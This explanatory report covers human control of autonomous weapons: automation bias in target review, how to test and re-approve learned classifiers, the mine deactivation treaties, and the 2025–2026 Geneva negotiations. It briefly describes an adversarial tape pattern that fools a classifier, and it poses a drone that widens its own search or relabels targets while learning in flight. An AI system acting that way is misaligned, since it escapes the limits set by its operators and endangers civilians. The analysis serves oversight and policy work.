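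The public evidence cannot settle the matter because it consists of interviews and official statements, not logs of how long officers spent on each name. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would not make the reviews any safer. If commanders accept a certain error rate and tell officers to act on the output, an officer who approves a wrong name may be following procedure rather than showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Training individual officers to be sceptical would do little to solve that problem.

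Even less is known about review times in the 2026 American campaign against Iran. US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a Bloomberg report, say the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions reports of civilian casualties, which added to concern about algorithms in targeting. Neither source reports how long anyone spent checking a target, or whether a wrong recommendation caused any of the deaths.

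Before 2026, an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two produced similar numbers of targets, the labour per target fell by about 99%. Much of the old work was presumably collecting and passing on data, which software can do well, but some of it may also have given people a chance to notice that something was wrong.

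### Do the remedies work?

Diplomats in Geneva have asked states to reduce automation bias, and militaries have several ways to try. The best evidence on most of these methods comes from aviation or laboratory tasks.

The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of any training course. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Army revised the system's software and tried out a new coordination centre to give crews a fuller picture of the air. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test that followed. The test unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard, so the result does not show what good training could achieve. By 2017 the Army was teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but it had not made their training much longer. Similar mistakes still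 occurred, especially when tests departed from the script.

A short introduction to AI might even make people more likely to defer to it. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. The survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it doesn't show that a course would have this effect. Hawley recommends long practice on difficult cases in which the machine is sometimes wrong, so that crews learn when to doubt it.

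**Showing uncertainty.** Both aircraft experiments described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. In the nine-country survey, describing an adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. In the later comparison, the young members of the public switched in 11.7% of rounds with advisers described as tested and 11.4% with the others, while the cadets switched in 8.5% and 4.6%. The cadets evidently paid attention to the description, but it could not help them in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were right only half the time.

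A warning about the case at hand is also more useful than a description of the whole system. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested such warnings with 30 flight instructors in a simulator, using a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This is good evidence from trained people under time pressure. But the benefit depends on the aid being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which may not be true of a learned classifier in unfamiliar conditions.

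A forced delay before firing helps only if people understand how it ends, and if new information arrives or they use the time to check. A short delay might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change. The F/A-18 was lost despite a measure meant to delay firing, because the tactical director did not know or did not remember what his order would do in automatic mode.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to slow people down as they chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Of the 199 participants, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. Answering first is not enough by itself, because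 all the participants in the aircraft and robot experiments answered first and many still gave way. Delay also suits a planned air strike much better than a drone that will hit its target in 12 seconds.

The closest evidence on requiring operators to give a reason comes from studies of people who know they will have to account for their decisions. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that this accountability reduced automation bias in a simulated flight task. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tried a similar approach with professional airline pilots in 1998 and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often, but the researchers' instructions did not make pilots feel that way.

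A box for typing a reason could therefore become a formality, particularly if "matches system identification" is an acceptable entry. Asking for evidence that did not come from the classifier would be more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that favours independent checking and warns that some explanations make misplaced trust more likely. Designers should also consider which decisions require a reason, because if operators must justify a veto but not an approval, letting the attack go ahead is easier.

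Giving each operator fewer weapons to supervise can help. In a 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight to new targets. Their performance and awareness of the situation were clearly worse with 16. However, 12 is not necessarily a safe number for other weapons. The participants were assigning missiles to targets, and an operator who must decide whether each target is a tank or a tractor may reach the limit much sooner. A smaller workload also does not fix misplaced trust, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had only one apparent missile to judge.

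## Testing a classifier and approving it again after changes

Before relying on an autonomous weapon, an army needs to know how often the weapon's classifier is wrong, whether the stop command works, and how often crews stop the attacks they should. These need separate tests, because even if the classifier mislabels only one tractor in a thousand, the crew may never notice the mistake.

### The classifier, the stop command and the crew

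The Department of Defense's test manual for AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), calls for testing a model inside the complete weapon and also allows testing it alone. Testers need a set of pictures that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. Otherwise the developers may tune the model to the test, even unintentionally, until its score predicts little about how it performs elsewhere. Under the manual, this set should also include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it offers no procedure for testing a route planner trained that way.

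The stop command is easier to test than the classifier because everyone agrees that the munition must not attack after a valid command. Engineers can connect the munition's computer to a simulator and send a command every ten seconds, which allows 3,000 trials in a little over eight hours without using up a munition. The trials should include damaged messages, restarts in mid-dive and commands that arrive just before the deadline. Some test flights are still necessary because a simulator may not reproduce problems such as the antenna losing the signal when the munition banks.

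Crews are the hardest to test. If the classifier is wrong in one attack out of 100, a crew that works through 3,000 simulated attacks will see only 30 mistakes. Testers can plant more, but people who see a mistake every few minutes will probably be more watchful than a crew in combat. Even with 100 planted mistakes spread over many crews, if the crews stop half of them, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

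Testers cannot find the rate of wrong attacks by multiplying the classifier's error rate by the share of planted mistakes that crews miss. If a classifier causes one wrong attack in 1,000 and crews stop 43% of planted mistakes, multiplication gives 0.57 wrong attacks per 1,000. The real rate could be higher, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones and a good decoy can fool both the classifier and the crew. The manual therefore also requires tests of how the model, the operators and the rest of the weapon work together.

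### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon fails with an unknown probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

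*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

The test is strict even for good weapons. A weapon that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

Testers cannot get such numbers from live firing. After ten perfect shots, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, puts the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile at about $1 million, so 3,000 shots would cost about $3 billion. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from recorded pictures, simulations and flights without a warhead.

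A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 9,900 were not targets, so that rate would produce about ten wrong flags. It would take about 30,000 trials without a false positive to show that the expected number is below one.

### When the calculation fails

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose testers use 3,000 pictures of civilian tractors, but these show only 30 tractors, 100 times each. If the classifier tends to get all the pictures of one tractor right or all of them wrong, the test is equivalent to about 30 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

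The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2,900 of the trials took place in sunshine and 100 in snow, the upper bound for snow is 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for each of ten combinations of terrain and weather takes 30,000 trials. Trials in familiar places, however many, can't establish a bound for an unfamiliar place, because the data the classifier receives there may differ from the test data (distribution shift).

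An enemy can make the calculation even less reliable, because the calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. Suppose that a pattern of tape on the roof makes the classifier label nine out of ten trucks as tanks, and that no truck in the 3,000 trials had this tape. If the enemy tapes half the trucks in a town to draw munitions away from its real tanks, the classifier will label 45% of the trucks as tanks, even though the testers did nothing wrong.

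Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries", and a guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) recommends adversarial testing, in which testers look for ways an enemy could fool the classifier. Developers can then fix the weaknesses the testers find. But if a team searches for a month and finds nothing, nobody can calculate a failure rate from that, because the team's ideas are not a random sample of what an enemy will try.

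### Legal weapon reviews

Lawyers also have to approve a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires a legal review before fielding any autonomous weapon. Weapons that need senior officials' approval also get a preliminary legal review before formal development.

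A lawyer can judge much about a rifle from its design, but depends on testers to judge a learned classifier, because its ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones varies with the place and the decision threshold. An approval should therefore name the target types, regions, threshold and model version it covers. A weapon that is lawful against warships on the open sea may be indiscriminate in a harbour full of ferries. Even after a careful review, a later attack may be unlawful, so the commander must still apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions each time.

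### Which changes need a new approval

Suppose the enemy starts covering its tanks with netting, and engineers retrain the model on Monday and want to load it onto the drones on Tuesday. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be quick to reprogram with new data, but it also requires testing after changes. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive doesn't define a substantial update or set how often the military should re-evaluate a retrained model. The separate clause on legal reviews covers any "modification", which the directive also doesn't define.

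The amount of software that changes is a poor guide. In the earlier example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one cut precision from about 80% to 32%, although the engineers changed only one number. It makes more sense to base the decision on how the weapon's behaviour or use will change:

| Change | Tests to repeat | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| More training pictures of approved targets in approved terrain | Classifier | If results fall outside the approved limits |
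| Lower decision threshold | Classifier and crew | If wrong attacks exceed the approved rate |
| New type of target | Classifier and crew | Yes |
| New region or season, same model | Classifier, on local pictures | Unless the approval already covers it |
| Model compressed to fit a smaller chip | Classifier, on that chip | If results fall outside the approved limits |
| New radio or stop software | Stop command and crew | If operators lose a way to stop attacks |

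The directive handles the last case by treating a weapon as having operating states, which for a loitering munition might be searching, homing and returning. After a software change, testers must look for new states, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. If an update lets the munition go from searching to homing while its link is down, the operator loses the veto even though the classifier hasn't changed.

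**Regression tests** compare the old and new models on the same cases. Suppose the old model mislabels 300 of 10,000 pictures and the new one mislabels 240. The new model might have corrected 150 of the old mistakes and made 90 new ones. If many of the new mistakes are mislabeled ambulances, the army should reject the update even though it makes fewer mistakes overall. Testers therefore have to compare results for individual pictures as well as totals, and set separate limits for the most serious mistakes.

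The Department of Defense warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so version records are necessary. An approval should cover one particular file of weights, not the method that produced it. Engineers can compute a *hash* of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single weight, and program the weapon to arm only if the hash is on an approved list. The record should link each hash to the training data, threshold, test results and approval. After a wrong attack, investigators could then rerun the same model on any surviving pictures.

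Strictly, every retrained model needs its own 3,000 clean trials, or 156,000 a year if engineers retrain it weekly. A computer can quickly test a model on that many recorded pictures, but people must keep collecting and labelling new ones. Crews cannot repeat their tests every week, which is a good reason to change the screen and controls much less often than the model.

Monitoring in use is supposed to catch what the tests missed. The directive requires a system for noticing changes in the surroundings, the input data and the way people use the weapon. Software can record each picture, score and veto, then alert engineers if the scores start to differ from those in testing. Finding actual mistakes takes longer. If the rate of wrong attacks rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, there is still a 37% chance of no wrong attacks in the next 100. Many mistakes will leave no record, because the munition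 destroys itself and nobody can safely inspect what it hit.

### American test capacity since 2025

The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check such testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and a failed anti-aircraft gun, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff.

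*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts 30 authorised civilian positions at the testing office in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter gives the number before the cuts as 126, but the audit's breakdown for May 2025 adds up to only 89. The testing office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a fall the audit attributes to several causes. These figures cover all weapons, not only autonomous ones.

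The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The Pentagon expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year, and GAO agrees that it streamlined some processes.

The gap is widest for weapons on the middle tier, a faster route into use. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons on that route even when the office doesn't oversee them, but the military service that wants the weapon may then also decide whether it has passed.

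Pentagon test policy also fits poorly with models that change often. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on the policy, including testing repeatedly during development and involving testers earlier. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Warren letter says the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) has asked for safeguards in case a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09, ordered in June 2026, shortens testing further.

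Outsiders can now see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said strengthened operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still online on 17 August, with no links to them, and republished them.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that another had crashed into it. That was a failure of navigation and control, not of target selection. The Patriot's mistakes in its operational test after the 2003 shootdowns are closer to the errors a classifier might make.

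### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings thinks proving that a weapon performs well matters more than having a person supervise it at the last minute. In one of her examples, from 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors in the accident. Cummings would have people certify in advance that a target is legitimate. For a weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets, testing would have to show that it is significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

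In her view, the Tomahawk already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings, while the learned vision systems of 2019 fell far short of it. Vision systems have improved since then. But she conceded that engineers could not predict when a vision model would misidentify something, and the recent radar experiments suggest that this is still a serious problem.

Another of Cummings's examples shows that certifying a weapon does not prevent people from giving it the wrong target. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates. Cummings accepts that people make such mistakes when choosing targets, but argues that at least it is clear who is accountable.

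The main objection is that nobody has agreed on which test a weapon must pass or what score it needs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that there are no binding standards for validating military AI. "Better than a human" is too vague a standard, because the human could be a pilot with five seconds to decide or an analyst with a day. The comparison also takes a lot of data. If people make ten mistakes per 1,000 decisions and the machine makes five, testers need about 4,700 cases from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

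Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that a voluntary group of states set shared benchmarks and keep updating them, while each government tests its own weapons and keeps the sensitive details secret. This could work for identification, since experts can usually agree on whether a picture shows a T-72 tank. Lawfulness is much harder to benchmark, because each case needs one correct answer and ten military lawyers may disagree about whether killing a sniper justifies the danger to a family in the next room. A certificate could establish that a weapon mislabels fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000 on a certain kind of road, but a commander would still have to decide whether that is good enough for a particular attack.

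## Deactivation rules in international law, from mines to autonomous weapons

In 1907, long before anyone could build a weapon that recognised its target, governments first required some weapons, mines and torpedoes, to make themselves harmless. A mine explodes when something sets off its fuze, often long after the person who laid it has left. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a web page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), includes mines among the weapons with autonomous functions already in use. The mine treaties are the closest precedent for a compulsory safety switch, and one of them sets a maximum failure rate.

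### Drifting mines and stray torpedoes

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many broke loose and went on sinking boats after the war. At the Hague conference of 1907, China's delegation reported that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference then adopted Hague Convention VIII, which contains three rules on deactivation:

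- A mine without an anchor must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

All three are automatic stops triggered by elapsed time, the weapon leaving its place or the end of the attack, so the weapon does not have to recognise anything. The one-hour clock starts when the crew loses control of the mine, much as a drone's lost-link timer starts when messages from the control station stop arriving.

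The convention had large gaps. States that did not yet own such mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The rules applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined the convention. Russia had not, so they did not formally apply in the First World War. The convention also provided for no inspections. Live mines still drift more than a century later, and one damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea in September 2022, during the war in Ukraine.

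### A failure rate written into a treaty

The CCW's original protocol on mines, adopted in 1980, allowed armies to scatter mines from aircraft or artillery if they accurately recorded where the mines were, or if each mine had a mechanism to neutralise it, either automatically or by remote control. An army that kept accurate records could therefore comply without fitting any kind of off switch.

Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, removed this choice for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The back-up is typically a battery that runs down and leaves the fuze without power. The two figures combine as follows:

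P(live after 120 days) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(back-up fails | self-destruction fails) ≤ 0.001.

If self-destruction fails in the permitted 10% of mines, the back-up may fail in only 1% of those, which leaves one mine in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001) able to explode after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just comply, 1,000 remain on the ground after 30 days, and ten can still explode after 120 days. The protocol sets no separate limit for the time in between, so all 1,000 could be live in the second month. Even after day 120, deminers have to treat all 1,000 as live because they cannot see which ten are.

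The limits apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, and no outside inspector tests them. States could delay compliance for up to nine years, as China and Pakistan did. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

Self-destructing mines performed worse in the field than the Pentagon's figures suggested. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to a 2002 GAO report, *Military Operations*. At the Pentagon's stated failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have remained, but a contractor clearing a single sector of Kuwait found nearly 2,000.

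That count may include mines that never armed, such as any that broke on landing. The protocol's limits cover only activated mines, so the count is not a failure rate in the protocol's sense, although a farmer who ploughs up a mine cannot tell whether it ever armed.

### Why the Ottawa Treaty banned these mines anyway

In December 1997, 19 months after Amended Protocol II was adopted, 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. It covers any mine designed to explode at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The United States asked for an exception for self-destructing mines that protect its anti-tank mines, but the other negotiators refused.

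The main argument for refusing was that self-destruction shortens the time a mine is dangerous, but the mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while it is live. The number of mines also mattered, because an army can scatter thousands in minutes and a tenth of them may fail to destroy themselves.

There were also practical arguments for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. An exception for expensive mines with timers would have favoured rich armies and given poorer ones a reason to keep their cheap mines. A total ban is also easier to check, because any mine in use is a violation, whereas nobody can see from the outside whether a mine's timer works.

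The American case had some basis, because old mines that stay live for decades had caused most of the civilian casualties, and mines that usually disarm within weeks are much less dangerous. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa Treaty and its total ban in 2025 and 2026. They remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its self-destruction rules now apply to any anti-personnel mines they scatter.

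The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, took a middle course. It exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten submunitions if each of them:

- weighs more than four kilograms
- is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

BONUS, a Swedish-French artillery shell that releases two submunitions, is one weapon that qualifies. Each submunition searches the ground below it for a vehicle and fires at what it finds, with no person confirming the target. The negotiators thus accepted a weapon that finds its own target, but they required automatic stops and limited how many targets one shell could attack.

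### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The draft that the GGE on LAWS produced in December 2025 takes its terms for automatic stops from mine law. Amended Protocol II defines *self-destruction* as a mechanism that destroys the munition and *self-neutralisation* as one that makes it inoperable. In *self-deactivation*, the munition becomes inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. The GGE draft adopts these terms but not the numerical limits that accompany them in mine law. It sets no maximum failure rate and no deadline in days or minutes, and it does not require a back-up.

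The draft's deactivation clause is also worded more weakly. The draft says that using certain weapons "is prohibited" and that states "shall refrain" from acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but it lists deactivation among measures that states "should" take. In treaty language, "should" is a recommendation, so a state that built a weapon with no means of deactivation would not break this clause. The list also begins with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a state could say that it secures human control by some other method.

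The "and/or" between timely deactivation and self-destruction lets a state choose only one of them. It could choose a weapon that eventually destroys itself but that nobody can recall, or one that obeys a recall command but has no automatic stop. An enemy could remove the second weapon's only safeguard by jamming the link. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require both safeguards, but it would also rule out munitions too cheap or too short-lived to carry a radio, which may be why the drafters avoided it.

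"Timely" is equally vague. Five minutes might be timely for a loitering drone that has not yet chosen a target, but a command that takes five seconds could be useless once the drone is diving.

The draft says that states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. It contains no figures, so a commander who permits a six-hour search of 500 square kilometres has limited both area and time. A single maximum for every weapon would make little sense, since six hours over an empty sea may endanger nobody. But the draft could have required commanders to set the limits before launch and justify them in writing.

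Under another clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters include the area, the duration and the permitted types of target.

Suppose a crew sends a drone to look for tanks for 20 minutes. If it finds none and extends its own search to 40 minutes, it has clearly changed a parameter. The case is harder if the drone keeps learning in flight and starts to label trucks parked near tanks as tanks. Its target list still contains only the word "tank", but it now attacks more kinds of object. The mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to prevent this too, though a state could argue that the change was not significant.

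The clause does not cover a frozen model that starts mislabeling tractors when snow falls, because the weapon has modified nothing. An operator could also satisfy it just by tapping "accept" when the drone prompts for permission to widen its search.

### From the draft to the report of September 2026

The December draft was provisional, and under its terms no part had reached consensus until the whole text had. UNODA lists further drafts from June and July 2026 and a revision circulated on 3 September. The group adopted its final report during the night of 4 September.

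Oh Se-jin compares the June draft with the final report in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). Readers can trace most of the changes since December by using the article together with statements by delegations and campaigners.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that is capable of this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
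| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Effects in attack | No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Deleted |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Number of autonomous attacks | States "should" limit it | Deleted |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Deleted |
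| Modified weapons | States "should" review significant modifications | Deleted |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |

The clause banning weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit caused one of the sharpest disputes. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another clause already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

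If the clause only repeated existing law, neither keeping nor deleting it would have changed any state's obligations. Israel's objection suggests that governments read existing law differently, which is a good reason to write it down. The American argument is weaker for the deleted clauses on the number of attacks and on mission parameters. IHL contains no such specific rules, so those clauses did more than repeat existing law.

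The June draft also added a clause to the December text. States were to ensure that they could adequately predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapons work. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions; traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. None of the four terms is in the final report.

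Turkey was right about predictability, but traceability is a much weaker requirement. With a record of commands, investigators could tell whether a veto arrived too late or the operator never sent one.

The new word order in "control and human judgment" also worried some delegations. According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep "human judgement and control", since "control" without "human" could be read to include control by a machine. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping an attack in progress. On this view, a safety switch is part of control because it lets a person stop an attack they judge to be wrong.

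The fate of the deactivation clause is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points the organisation wanted to keep. Neither its later criticism of the report nor France's list of missing elements mentions the loss of this clause. That is only weak evidence that the clause survived, because neither document mentions the limit on the number of attacks, which was deleted.

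The report does not oblige any state to fit a switch, whatever became of the clause. Panama pointed out at a meeting a week later that the elements are not binding, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey had gone further on the last day of the talks. The United Nations transcript records its understanding that even the paragraphs containing "must" reflect only obligations that each state already had, including the paragraph on legal reviews, which were only a recommendation in the December draft. Turkey also said that, in its view, weapons may act autonomously, including to protect themselves, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

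### Why Human Rights Watch called the report watered down

Human Rights Watch described the final report as "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. It objected to the removal of the four terms, the reference to ethics, and references to design and development. It also objected that the text now covered only international humanitarian law rather than all international law.

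Leaving design and development out of a rule matters a great deal for a safety switch, because engineers have to decide early whether a munition will have a receiver that can take an abort command during its dive, a separate power supply for its timer and a monitor outside the AI software. A commander who receives a munition without these features can only decide where and when to use it, so a rule that covers only use comes too late to secure most kinds of switch.

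The narrower legal scope matters mostly outside war. International humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, but police and border guards could also acquire autonomous weapons. Human rights law generally lets these officers use lethal force only as a last resort.

Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. It welcomed the definition, the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and the statement that compliance requires human control and judgment. Governments that had disagreed for more than a decade accepted all of this by consensus. Austria's delegation complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

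The definition of an autonomous weapon may also make a deactivation rule hard to apply. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari argues that components "operating together" is a looser idea than functional integration. In a military network, one sensor may detect a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. If all of this counts as one weapon, a rule requiring an off switch would need to specify which part must stop, because switching off one launcher achieves little if the network passes the target to another.

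The chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. This helps regulate weapons with several modes. A drone that can attack by itself falls under the definition even if its maker sells it as a weapon that waits for approval.

### The ICRC's case for going beyond a switch

Shortly before the last session, the ICRC proposed two additions that do not depend on a person intervening in time. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. Both the wording and the reasoning closely follow the Ottawa Treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians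 or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

The second proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that can be lawfully targeted while it carries troops may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it. The December draft included a version of this restriction, but it was gone by July.

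These proposals would stop learned classifiers from making some of the judgements they are least suited to. Under either proposal, a classifier could still mistake a tractor for a tank, or correctly identify a tank whose crew has surrendered. The ICRC therefore also wanted to keep the operational measures in the July draft, including limits on each mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

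The main objection to a ban on targeting people comes from armies that expect to fight infantry. A state defending a long border with few soldiers could argue that the ban would deprive it of a weapon its enemy will use anyway. The five states that left the Ottawa Treaty gave similar reasons for wanting mines.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. They gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to Jurist, they left open whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group is to recommend one when it finishes drafting.

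Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, had wanted a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries support such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. One diplomat from the supporters' side called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

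Support had grown quickly, though the counts measure different things. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 during the November conference, including states merely open to negotiating a binding instrument. The 70 CCW members in favour are a majority of its 128, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate.

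The United States favoured voluntary norms. According to Reaching Critical Will, it had earlier told the GGE that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. At the preparatory meeting in September, it praised the report's explanation of control and human judgment and asked for more time to discuss how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons.

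Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could bring large advantages. It wanted the GGE to remain a place for discussion. In November it also raised procedural objections.

China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has consistently held that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But China defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper lists, among their basic characteristics, that nobody can terminate them once they have started. Under that definition, adding an off switch could exempt a weapon from the ban, however little time the operator has to use it.

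European governments disagreed on how to proceed. Austria wanted a protocol and said another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France could support negotiations but was willing to accept less for the sake of consensus. It wanted experts to return to several missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a system can change its mission parameters. Britain emphasised keeping broad agreement within the CCW and did not ask for a treaty.

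The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the old one was only for elements of one. But the states that deleted the clauses on mission parameters and the number of attacks will have the same power to block them in 2028.

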